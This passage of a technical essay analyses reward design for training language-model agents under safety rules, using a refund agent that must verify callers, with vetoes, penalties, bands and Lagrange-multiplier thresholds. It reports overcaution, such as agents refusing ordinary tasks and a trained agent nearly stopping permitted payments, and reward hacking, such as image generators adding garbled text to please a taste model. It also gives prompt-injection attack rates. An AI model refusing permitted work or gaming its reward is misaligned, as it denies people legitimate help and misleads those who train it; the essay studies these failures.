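They also prove a weaker guarantee that holds for any slack τ. In the long run, the loss on the top aim is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ again discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.001, the loss can reach 0.1. If the penalty for an unverified payment is 1, that allows a loss of a tenth of that penalty per attempt, which is large for such a small slack. The guarantee covers only the two most important aims.

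A second family of methods adjusts the model's parameters directly, as GRPO does. These methods first raise the highest-priority reward, then raise the next one while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first close to the level it has reached. In practice, the model trains on all the rewards together and learns the lower-priority ones more slowly. Each update uses an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards, but the training program keeps changing the weights. This adjustment creates the priority, so the priority can hold even though no fixed weight represents it.

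Unlike with a cost threshold, the developer doesn't have to know beforehand how safe the agent can become. But the guarantee applies only after training, and the agent may commit many violations while it learns. Those violations are acceptable in a simulator but not with real accounts.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a thresholded form of strict priority for machines such as cars and robots that learn from recorded data. The method first trains the agent to minimize a safety cost, then trains the same model to earn reward. Because the second phase could erase what the first one taught, a multiplier raises the penalty whenever the cost exceeds a set limit. Lowering the cost further below the limit earns nothing. With one cost and one reward, the result is essentially a cost threshold. The order matters more when there are several costs, as for a car that must first avoid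 collisions, then obey traffic rules, then keep its passengers comfortable.

### A penalty of 10 against 3 points

Rewards for language models mostly turn the priority back into one number. The reward for ToolRLA, Liu's assistant for financial advisers, adds three terms that each range from 0 to 1 (correct format, correct use of tools and efficiency) and subtracts 10 if the agent breaks a regulation. An otherwise perfect trajectory with a violation scores −7, while any compliant trajectory scores at least 0.

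Any penalty above 3 would rank finished trajectories in the same order. But Liu reports, without giving reasons or figures, that a penalty of 5 "proved insufficient" and that 20 brought no further gain.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests one explanation. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one breaks a regulation but is otherwise perfect, four are compliant and score 3, and three are compliant but clumsy and score 1. These are the advantages:

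| Penalty | Violating attempt | Compliant, scores 3 | Compliant, scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.19 | +0.83 | −0.38 |
| 10 | −2.53 | +0.63 | 0 |
| 20 | −2.62 | +0.51 | +0.20 |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 discourages the violation 15% more strongly, and raising it to 20 adds only another 3%. The effect levels off because a lone violating attempt in a group of eight can't get an advantage below −2.65. With a penalty of 5, training also discourages clumsy but compliant attempts, such as an awkward refusal to forecast a fund's returns. With a penalty of 10, it neither discourages nor encourages them.

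Uncertainty may also have mattered, because an agent can't always tell whether a phrase will count as a violation. If a bolder answer earns 1 extra point, it raises the expected reward when the chance of a violation is below 20% with a penalty of 5, and below 10% with a penalty of 10. By that logic, a penalty of 20 should have helped further. Perhaps it didn't because few detectable violations were left to prevent, since the penalty applied to fewer than 3% of trajectories after 1,000 training steps.

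It is also unclear how much the penalty reduced violations. In Liu's tests on 500 real queries, a version with the same penalty but a simpler score for tool use had a violation rate of 6.2%, compared with 6.5% for a version trained only on success or failure. The finished assistant's rate was 0.8%, but Liu credits most of that improvement to a later stage of training on 2,038 pairs of replies that compliance officers had ranked.

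The checker was good at catching flat promises of returns but less good at catching subtler breaches. In one example, an adviser asked about large withdrawals, and the assistant added that the client "may be losing confidence in the market". The checker passed this unsupported guess about the client's state of mind. A penalty of any size has no effect on violations that the checker doesn't flag.

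ToolRLA provides better evidence for strictness within the score for tool use, which is

correctness = (no invented tool names) × (share of required tools called) × (accuracy of the inputs)

The first factor is 1 or 0, so an invented tool name reduces the whole score to zero. When Liu added the three factors instead of multiplying them, tool errors rose from 15% to 22% and the task completion rate fell from 88% to 80%. Liu attributes this to the model learning to make up for choosing the wrong tool by filling in its inputs accurately.

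The additive version did no better than a plain success-or-failure reward, which gave 21% errors and 82% completion. So partial credit helped in this case only when a good score on one part couldn't make up for a bad score on another. The comparison tested competence at calling tools, so it is only indirect evidence about serious violations.

### What a veto still trades

The table compares a veto with other designs for the refund agent. The veto row starts from the original weights, with 5 for verification.

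| Reward | Flawless | Verified, 3 of 9 formalities | Unverified, 9 of 9 | Unverified, 0 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, verification worth 5 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Bands, verification worth 10 | 19 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Penalty of 10 for no verification | 9 | 3 | −1 | −10 |
| Veto | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The bands and the penalty differ by 10 points in every column, so they have the same effect in GRPO. The veto also ranks verified trajectories first, but gives all unverified ones the same score, which hurts learning.

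None of these designs gives verification strict priority in the agent's average behavior. Under the veto, an agent that always verifies but keeps only three formalities earns 8 points per call. An agent that verifies on 60% of calls and does perfect paperwork averages 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so it scores higher even though it pays 40% of callers without verifying them. This happens because the reward leaves out the first number in the pair that Shakerinava and colleagues derive.

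A large fixed bonus for verification narrows the loophole. If a verified trajectory earned 100 points plus 1 per formality, and an unverified one earned nothing, the second agent would have to verify on about 94.5% of calls to match the first. The developer is again choosing a weight, although a veto with a bonus gives no credit for formalities on an unverified payment.

### Vetoes and gates in use

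*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a full veto on models that follow written instructions. During training, a language model compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1 and, if the high score comes from a loophole, rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the model being trained returned a Python script. The new rule prohibited programming scripts, and any answer that broke it scored zero.

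The researchers compared this veto with a version that averaged the new rules in with the ordinary criteria. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on two measures of how well models follow instructions. It scored 82.9 on InfoBench with the veto and 80.8 with averaging, and 5.3 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. They explain that averaging let the model make up for breaking a new rule by doing better on other criteria. The veto's gains are consistent across their benchmarks but modest.

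They also warn that a veto magnifies the effect of a badly written rule. When the language model looked for loopholes without a reference answer, human reviewers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had one. Training on the less reliable decisions lowered the InfoBench score to 77.4, below the 81.2 from ordinary criteria alone. A refund company takes a similar risk if it vetoes every payment to a new bank account, because some customers really have changed banks.

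*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a softer gate for questions about images. It divides criteria into essential and additional ones and scores each from 0 to 1. The whole reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score below 1. Otherwise the reward is an ordinary weighted sum. Trust-Anchored Gating, which kept models solving mathematics problems instead of guessing, likewise gives no credit for minor aims until the model achieves the main one.

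This gate can reject good attempts because it uses scores that the program has rescaled within each group to bring out small differences. If every attempt passes a criterion but their scores differ, rescaling gives the best attempt 1 and the worst 0.5. An attempt that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria gets no reward if another attempt does slightly better on each. Yes-or-no rules such as verification avoid the problem, since rescaling leaves a clear pass at 1 and a clear failure at 0. The method as a whole beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but the main comparison doesn't isolate the gate's contribution.

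A one-sided veto takes away less because it cancels only positive rewards. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained image generators partly on a model of human taste. The generators learned to score well through tricks such as adding garbled text and making storybook illustrations look like photographs. When a detector finds such a trick, the veto removes any positive reward from the taste model but leaves a negative one unchanged. Avoiding the trick earns no extra reward.

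They compared this with adding avoidance to the sum as another term. In comparisons judged by a Gemini model, images from the generator trained with the veto beat the untrained generator's 63.5% of the time, against 52.6% for the additive version. The veto also did better with a second taste model and a second judge. With the additive term, a dull image gained reward for containing no garbled text, which gave the model an easy extra way to raise its reward. With the veto, two equally unappealing images got the same taste reward whether or not one contained the trick.

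But the generator trained without any detectors won 64.2% of its comparisons, so the veto avoided the additive term's damage but did not improve on having no detectors. All these results come from a single training run per setting. With the main taste model, the veto's win rate fell to 55.9% without the step of deciding in advance which prompts each detector applied to.

A one-sided veto is too weak a response to an unverified payment. It leaves the other reward terms in place, so a well-documented breach could still earn a positive total reward, and it adds no penalty when the term it acts on is already negative. A serious violation should cancel the whole score, so this kind of veto suits only faults that undermine one part of it.

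### A priority rule that pays for failure

*EvoIdeator* shows how easily a developer can get such a rule backwards. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B to write research proposals and scores them on nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method. Four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic and defines it as follows:

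if the proposal meets at least four primary criteria: reward = number of primary criteria met

otherwise: reward = number of all criteria met

The idea is that secondary criteria should help early in training and then stop mattering. But the second line can give a higher total than the first:

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Any number | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | Any number | 4 |
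| 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 7 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 6 |
| 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 |
| 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 |

A proposal that misses two primary criteria can score 7, while one that meets all five scores 5. A well-presented proposal that meets only one primary criterion ties with the best possible proposal. Revising a proposal in the third row to meet a fourth primary criterion lowers its score by 3 points.

After one round of feedback and revision, the trained model still did better than the untrained one on all five primary criteria, with method rising from 0.39 to 0.58 and risk from 0.19 to 0.35. Its proposals met an average of about 3.2 primary criteria, so most probably fell under the second line, where the reward is a plain count of all nine criteria. Training also lasted only 100 steps. The faulty step matters more as a model improves, because a strong model reaches the point where meeting another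 primary criterion lowers its reward.

The formula could be corrected by giving each number of primary criteria met its own band of scores. If the reward were five times the number of primary criteria met plus the number of secondary ones, a proposal that met all five primary criteria would score at least 25, and one that missed any would score at most 24. The two counts have only 30 possible combinations, so a developer can list them all and check their order before training.

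### Learning only from clean successes

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* avoids having to choose a number by training only on whether each trajectory is accepted or rejected. A trajectory is accepted only if it completes the task and contains no tool call that the operating policy forbids.

In the first stage, Qwen3-8B learns to imitate its own accepted trajectories. In the second, it learns from the 113 pairs of clean and violating trajectories described earlier. The program cuts off each violating trajectory right after the turn with the first forbidden call, so the negative signal falls on that part. The table shows results on new tasks. An attack succeeds if the hidden instructions achieve their goal. The last two rows are alternative versions of the second stage.

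| Training | Trajectories with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitating all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Imitating violation-free successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then pairs with violating trajectories | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Then pairs with violation-free failures | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |

Accepting only successes without violations did little for compliance, because most successful trajectories already had none. The large drop in violations came from the second stage, which used pairs that showed the model violations to avoid. When the failures in those pairs contained no violations, the violation rate didn't fall at all.

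Some of the improvement came from the agent doing less. In travel tasks, the completion rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7% in one run, and the agent no longer completed any task that required it to make a change, such as adding a calendar entry. Permitted payments in banking fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories. The accepted training trajectories contained no legitimate payments, so the model had little chance to learn which ones were allowed. In a separate test on airline bookings, an agent trained on pairs made no changes in 60 simulated conversations but still passed 31.7% of them. A lexicographic order that puts "no violations" first can rank such an agent below a careful one that does the work only if the two tie on violations and task success counts next.

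The checker caused some of this by refusing actions that customers had asked for. Of 71 successful training trajectories that it marked as violating, 26 contained such a refusal. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* therefore recommends replaying the untrained agent's trajectories through the checker before making a rule absolute, to confirm that it doesn't reject actions customers requested.

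## What is lost when every serious violation is punished alike?

A full veto gives a trajectory zero whether the agent makes one unverified payment or five. In 1970 the economist George Stigler objected to penalties of this kind, pointing out that a thief who faces the same punishment for taking five dollars as for taking five thousand may as well take the five thousand. He called the incentive to avoid the greater harm marginal deterrence, and to provide it, each further harm should add to the penalty. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied marginal deterrence in 1994 for authorities that monitor all offenses at the same rate but can punish them differently. A checker that covers whole trajectories is in a similar position because it already processes the steps after a breach.

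### Ten steps left

Suppose the refund agent pays an unverified caller at step 3 and has ten steps left. It can alert the fraud team, which leaves time for only four formalities. It can complete all nine formalities and say nothing. Or it can complete all nine and send the caller a second payment. With 1 point per formality, three penalty schemes give these scores:

| What the agent does next | Veto | 10 points off, once | 10 points off per violation |
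|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts the fraud team, keeps 4 formalities | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Keeps all 9 formalities | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Keeps all 9, makes a second unverified payment | 0 | −1 | −11 |

Under the veto, nothing the agent does in those ten steps affects its reward. Under the one-time penalty, the second payment adds no further penalty, and it increases the total reward if the agent also earns a point for each request resolved. Only the penalty per violation discourages the second payment.

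When the call to the fraud team and the second payment get the same score, training discourages them equally. Unlike Stigler's thief, a language model doesn't weigh up its punishment.

None of the three schemes rewards that call, which loses the agent points on five formalities. The operating policy needs a rule, weighted above 5, that requires the agent to report a mistaken payment. The developer should write it as a penalty for staying silent, because a bonus for reporting could make it worthwhile to pay first and report afterwards.

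Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the OpenEnv reward library, describes a component that returns zero at the first failed check and skips the rest. Skipping them saves money when they need another language model, but it leaves the developer with no record of any later violations.

### Groups with nothing to compare

A strict reward also leaves GRPO with more groups in which every attempt scores zero. If 5% of attempts are clean, only 34% of groups of eight contain at least one clean attempt (1 − 0.95⁸). For the earlier agent that follows each of ten rules 80% of the time, 60% of groups do.

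Larger groups help, but at a clean rate of 5%, a group needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of including at least one clean one. A developer can also discard the empty groups and draw new ones, which at that rate requires generating about three groups for each usable one. Bansal and colleagues did this in their graded run but not in their pass/fail run, because redrawing would have hidden the stall they wanted to measure. Redrawing, as well as partial credit, may therefore have contributed to their small improvement in search results.

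A veto on serious violations alone loses much less than a reward that requires following every rule. If the agent verifies 80% of callers on average, the chance that all eight attempts at a call skip verification is about 3 in a million. But the agent can do much worse on hard calls. If it pays 95% of the callers who have lost their security code, 66% of the groups for those calls contain no attempt without the violation, so the agent learns least from the veto on the calls where it is most likely to break the rule.

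### All-or-nothing against fractional rewards

Direct comparisons of all-or-nothing and graded rewards have produced conflicting results. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a second model to check each answer against a list of criteria for that instruction. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if the answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The fractional reward was the share of criteria met, and a hybrid averaged the two. The test used 1,645 conversations written by experts, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

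The untrained model passed 51.4% of the time. Training raised this to 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% with the fractional one. The paper reports 55.7% for the hybrid, but the hybrid's three category scores average 52.8%, so it may have done worse than the fractional reward. He et al. suspect that the strict reward stops the model from settling for a subset of the criteria, and that fractional scores are more exposed to the checker's mistakes. The test also measures exactly what the all-or-nothing reward trains, and a model that already passes half the time will seldom produce a group with no passing attempts.

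*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for models trained on constraints such as making each paragraph longer than the last. Before training, Qwen3-4B met every constraint in 5.2% of the paper's test instructions. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.5%, while training with the fractional reward raised it to 12.8%, so partial credit worked better even when only full compliance counted.

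Programming offers a third case, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared a reward for passing every test with a reward for the share passed. In their main setup, partial credit sped up early learning, but final performance was nearly the same under both rewards. In 97% of cases, a training problem was solvable under both rewards or under neither. The table gives the share of problems solved for code and average benchmark scores for the other cases.

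| Task and model | All-or-nothing | Fractional |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated instructions, Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| Scoped constraints, Qwen3-4B | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| Scoped constraints, Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 53.3 |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9 | 22.8 |

The programming study attributes the lack of improvement to partial passes being a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. A brute-force program can pass most of the tests without being close to a real solution, while a nearly correct one can fail many of them. Rewarding partial passes therefore pushes the model in directions that tend to cancel out. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes a related error with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Even if each easy test has a lower weight, a program that does better on the easy tests can outscore one that makes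 progress on the hard ones, just as nine formalities outweigh verification. To correct this, the paper also divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain when partial credit can hurt training. They prove, for a simplified model, that training can stay stuck near outputs with mediocre rewards for an arbitrarily long time if those outputs are much more common at the start than the best ones. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. There were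 exceptions to these patterns, including one pair of very unequal difficulty that the model learned only with partial credit.

If a refund agent finds paperwork easy but struggles to refuse unverified callers, a graded reward can favor good paperwork over refusing them. *Physics-R1* (2026) found a similar danger in physics problems, where a denser reward can favor good mathematical formatting over physics when every answer in a group is wrong. The paper therefore recommends a right-or-wrong reward for these problems.

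### The agent that refuses

An agent can also avoid serious violations by refusing to do the job. With the original weights, a polite refusal earns 5 points for not breaking the verification rule and, if it follows seven of the nine formalities, 7 more, for a total of 12. Attempting the refund scores 14 if all goes well but, under a veto, 0 if the agent commits a serious violation. The attempt therefore has a higher expected score than the refusal only if the chance of a serious violation is below one in seven, or about 14%.

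Ten extra points for a completed refund would raise that limit to 50%. Grading the violation would also raise it, to 20% if asking one security question instead of two scored 4 rather than 0. The agent would take on more difficult calls and accept a higher risk of mishandling them.

Safety training often produces this kind of caution. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to refuse toxic requests. Two of the models resisted more than 90% of attacks, but rejection rates for harmless requests that looked toxic rose above 20%. Early in training, the models also refused about 10% of normal requests. These models learned by imitating refusals, so the results are evidence about refusal training but provide little evidence about vetoes. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason about a user's intent only partly reduces over-refusal, according to *Addressing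 Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026).

Agents can pick up the habit of refusing ordinary tasks without any training. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) put examples of refusals into agents' context before giving them ordinary tasks. After 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none, though Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8%.

The evidence from agents trained on operating policies is mixed. As described earlier, the agent in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* almost stopped making permitted payments in banking tasks. But the researchers also built 41 pairs of nearly identical situations, with a tool call forbidden in one and allowed in the other. Training cut the agent's rate of forbidden calls from 56.1% to zero and raised its rate of permitted calls from 19.5% to 24.4%. A smaller model showed the same pattern. The situations came from the training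 tasks, so the agent may have learned the distinction only for situations similar to those in training.

The placement of the negative signal also mattered. The agent made 10 of the 41 permitted calls when the program cut off each violating example at the forbidden call, and 7 when it cut at a random point. That is a small difference from one training run, but it fits the idea that penalizing a whole trajectory also discourages the harmless steps in it.

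A uniform penalty doesn't necessarily make an agent overcautious. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) subtracted a fixed amount from the reward of any trajectory with a violation. On its simulated tasks, the trained agents did more authorized work than the untrained model. They also committed fewer profitable violations than either the untrained model or one trained on task reward alone. Every task had a permitted way to finish, so the agents never had to choose between breaking a rule and giving up. A refund call from someone who has lost their security code has no permitted way to finish unless the company provides one, such as a transfer to a human colleague.

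### Grading below the clean trajectories

A developer can grade serious violations without letting any of them outrank clean work, by confining them to a band of scores below every clean trajectory. One such score for the refund agent is

no serious violation: score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (formalities kept / 9)

k serious violations: score = b / 2^(k − 1)

where b, the top of the lower band, must be less than 0.5. Paperwork earns nothing after a serious violation, and every further violation halves the score, so the agent never reaches a floor where the next one is free.

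P, which verifies the caller but keeps only three formalities, scores 0.67. With b = 0.4, the tidy breach S scores 0.4. Let T be a trajectory with two unverified payments and perfect paperwork, which scores 0.2. The order is right, but the width of the band still affects training. In a GRPO group with one P, four S and three T, the advantages are:

| Attempts | Veto | b = 0.4 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
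| 1 P | +2.65 | +2.07 | +2.63 |
| 4 S | −0.38 | +0.28 | −0.27 |
| 3 T | −0.38 | −1.06 | −0.52 |

With the wide band, training reinforces S because S scores above the group average, even though it ranks below P. The narrow band discourages both kinds of breach, and the double breach more strongly.

A narrow band isn't enough when a group contains no clean attempt. In a group of four S and four T, S gets +1 and T gets −1 whatever the value of b, so the agent learns to skip verification once instead of twice. Under the veto, it would have learned nothing from this group. The developer can leave out the division by the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages to ±0.025 when b = 0.1, or reset any positive advantage of a violating trajectory to zero, so that training discourages T without encouraging or discouraging S.

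Counting violations also gives a ten-dollar payment the same weight as a ten-thousand-dollar one. If the amounts matter, the developer can replace k with a measure of harm, as long as the resulting score stays inside the lower band.

Wen and colleagues used a related design. If an answer meets m of n constraints, its score is

(m + average closeness on the broken constraints) / n

where closeness falls from 1 towards 0 as a violation gets larger. An answer that meets eight of ten constraints always scores at least 0.8 and less than 0.9, so near misses can't add up to a constraint actually met. This reward raised Qwen3-4B's average to 52.8, compared with 50.0 for the plain fraction. Without the bands, a simple average of closeness scores reached 51.6. On Qwen3-8B, removing the bands lowered full compliance from 19.6% to 16.0%, which was below the plain fraction's 17.7%. The design counts all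 constraints equally, though, so a serious rule would still need its own band.

When the language model acting as judge is unsure whether the agent kept a rule, a softer gate may work better than a strict one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links criteria that depend on one another. If a strong prerequisite fails, the dependent criteria keep 20% of their credit, or more if the judge is less certain of the failure. On medical, legal and writing tasks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 with this method, 66.4 with a plain weighted sum and 64.0 with a strict gate. The three methods ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B.

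If the nine formalities depended on verification in this way, an unverified trajectory could earn at most 1.8 points from them, and a verification weight of 5 would be more than enough. With more than 25 formalities, that weight would again be too small. The tests measured average quality, not how often a soft gate lets a serious violation through. When a program can check a rule, such as one requiring verification before payment, there is little uncertainty for a soft gate to account for.

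### Warm-ups and demonstrations

Partial credit may be needed only at the start. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B a family of programming puzzles in an invented language, none of which it could solve in 128 attempts. The model learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. When it was rewarded for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct.

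The researchers then used the fractional reward as a warm-up and switched to the all-or-nothing one. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the model suddenly learned the method and ended up solving nearly all the puzzles. Li, Liu and colleagues also tried a warm-up in their programming study, but found no clear benefit with a model that could already solve many of the problems. A warm-up seems to help mainly when the model almost never produces a clean attempt.

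A warm-up on the original weighted sum could teach the refund agent to skip verification before the strict reward begins. The mathematics models that had learned to guess never recovered after their reward changed, so the warm-up should already score violations in a lower band.

Training on demonstrations is a more direct way to reach the same starting point. If imitating good trajectories raises the clean rate from 5% to 30%, the share of groups of eight with at least one clean attempt rises from 34% to 94%. The demonstrations have to include the hard calls, such as those that require a polite refusal and then a transfer to a colleague. Otherwise the agent improves on calls it already handled well, and the groups for the hard calls still contain no clean attempts.

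### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards a developer can add without changing which behavior is best. They start from a potential Φ, a number for how promising each situation is. Each step then earns

extra reward = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ again discounts later rewards. Verifying the caller might raise the potential, for example, and losing the connection might lower it. With γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel and the extras add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so the agent can't earn more by going round in circles. No other form keeps the best behavior unchanged in every possible environment. When attempts can end in different situations, the potential must also be the same at every ending, normally zero.

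An ordinary compliance score fails this last condition because it leaves S and P with different amounts at the end. A score that meets the condition is harmless but also useless in the usual form of GRPO. The extras add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at a task, so subtracting the group mean removes it.

Shaping can help only if training credits each step separately. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) does this for models that use tools to answer questions. A second network estimates the expected final reward before and after each segment of an attempt, and the segment is credited with the difference. For a refund agent under a veto, the estimate would fall to zero at the unverified payment, so that step would be penalized rather than the earlier courtesies. But the estimate would stay at zero for the remaining ten steps, so this doesn't restore marginal deterrence. In the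 paper, the average score was 48.2 with a graded final reward and 48.0 with a right-or-wrong one.

Shang and colleagues add that ranking behaviors correctly isn't enough to make a reward good for training. A reward that does this can still slow learning if it draws the model towards mediocre outputs.

### Can a mild breach pay under safe completions?

OpenAI applied a graded penalty in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for answers to sensitive requests:

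reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a fully compliant answer, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives, so the model can earn a good reward without giving the user what they asked for. Before this stage, the model learns from example answers after a judge model removes the unsafe ones.

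Under this formula, a severe violation gets no reward, but a mild one can get more than a compliant answer. Suppose a compliant answer has a helpfulness of 0.5, and a more detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a safety score of 0.7. Their rewards are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so training favors the mild violation. A violation gets the higher reward whenever its safety score exceeds the compliant answer's helpfulness divided by the violating answer's helpfulness, here 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If the detailed answer were instead fully safe 70% of the time and severely unsafe otherwise, its reward would also average 0.63, so training can also favor answers that risk a severe violation.

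To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe completions and one to refuse unsafe requests. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful on average. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found its answers more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30% of the time.

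The safe-completion model did worse on only one kind of request, malicious requests for help with illegal acts, where it gave unsafe answers slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI think these extra failures were probably minor. That would be expected if the formula sometimes rewards mild breaches, but the two models also learned from different example answers, so the reward may not be the cause.

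For a chatbot, some slightly too detailed answers may be acceptable if there are fewer dangerous ones. In the refund case, a safety score of 0.7 might mean that the agent asked one security question where the rules require two. If the money can still go to an impostor, the company should score that call below the least helpful compliant call. Multiplying the scores doesn't guarantee this.

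## What does a cost threshold permit?

The standard form of a cost threshold is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Each trajectory has a reward and a separate cost, and training looks for the behavior that solves

maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the threshold. Suppose each unverified payment costs 1 and d is 0.02. The refund agent may then average two unverified payments per hundred calls, and it earns as much as it can within that limit. The developer no longer has to say how many reason codes an unverified payment is worth, but does have to say how many unverified payments are acceptable.

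### How the multiplier finds its level

Training programs usually enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret as the price of a violation. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the program records the average cost.
2. The program scores each trajectory as reward − λ × cost.
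3. It updates the agent to raise that score.
4. It updates the multiplier to max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d)), where α sets the size of the step.

The price therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, but never drops below zero.

Suppose one caller in ten has lost the security code, and paying such a caller earns 3.6 points more than turning them away. Let d be 0.02 and α be 12.5, and assume the agent adapts fully to each new multiplier.

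| Round | λ | Callers without a code | Unverified payments per call | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Agent pays all | 0.10 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | Agent pays all | 0.10 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | Agent pays all | 0.10 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | Agent pays all | 0.10 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | Agent pays none | 0 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 3.75 | Agent pays none | 0 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 3.5 | Agent pays all | 0.10 | +1 |
| 8 | 4.5 | Agent pays none | 0 | −0.25 |

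From round 7, the pattern repeats every five rounds. The agent pays every caller without a code in one round and none of them in the next four, so it averages exactly the limit of 0.02 unverified payments per call. But the developer has to release one version of the agent, and that version makes either five times as many unverified payments as the limit allows or none at all.

Real training moves in smaller steps, so the swings are gentler, but they can still matter. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) found in a small experiment that one standard method was still oscillating at the end of training, and the final agent it produced broke the limit. Two methods designed to damp the swings came close to the best permitted behavior. An older damping method hardly oscillated but earned much less reward than it could have.

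Setting the limit to zero causes a different problem. *ReLOAD* (2023) points out that a measured cost can't be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and training increasingly ignores the task. A refund agent that occasionally violates policy would face a growing penalty until refusing every refund scored best. A small positive limit avoids this only by permitting some violations.

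### A weight found by training

Once the multiplier has settled, the agent is maximizing an ordinary weighted sum, with λ as a severity weight set during training. If the company later made completed refunds worth more, so that paying a caller without a code earned 5 points instead of 3.6, a fixed penalty of 4 would no longer deter the agent. With continued training, the multiplier would rise until the agent was back within its limit.

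In the example, the best permitted agent pays exactly a fifth of the callers without a code. No fixed weight makes this the single best behavior. At a weight of 3.5 the best agent pays all of these callers, and at 3.7 it pays none. At 3.6 every fraction scores the same, so the reward doesn't favor a fifth over any other. The solution is a mixture of two strategies, and a weighted sum can at most give the two equal scores.

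Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the required behavior. They keep updating the multiplier while the agent works and let the agent observe the current value, so that it switches between strategies in the right proportion. For refunds, that would mean paying callers without a code during some periods and refusing them during others. A company might find this hard to explain to the callers it refused.

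The problem is less sharp for language models, because their training usually includes a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Under a formula that Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, build on, the odds that the agent pays a caller without a code are

starting odds × e^((3.6 − λ)/β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, a weight of 3.74 makes the agent pay a fifth of these callers. A suitable fixed weight therefore exists, but the developer would have to hit it precisely, since a weight of 3.6 gives 50% and a weight of 3.9 gives 5%.

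### Safe RLHF

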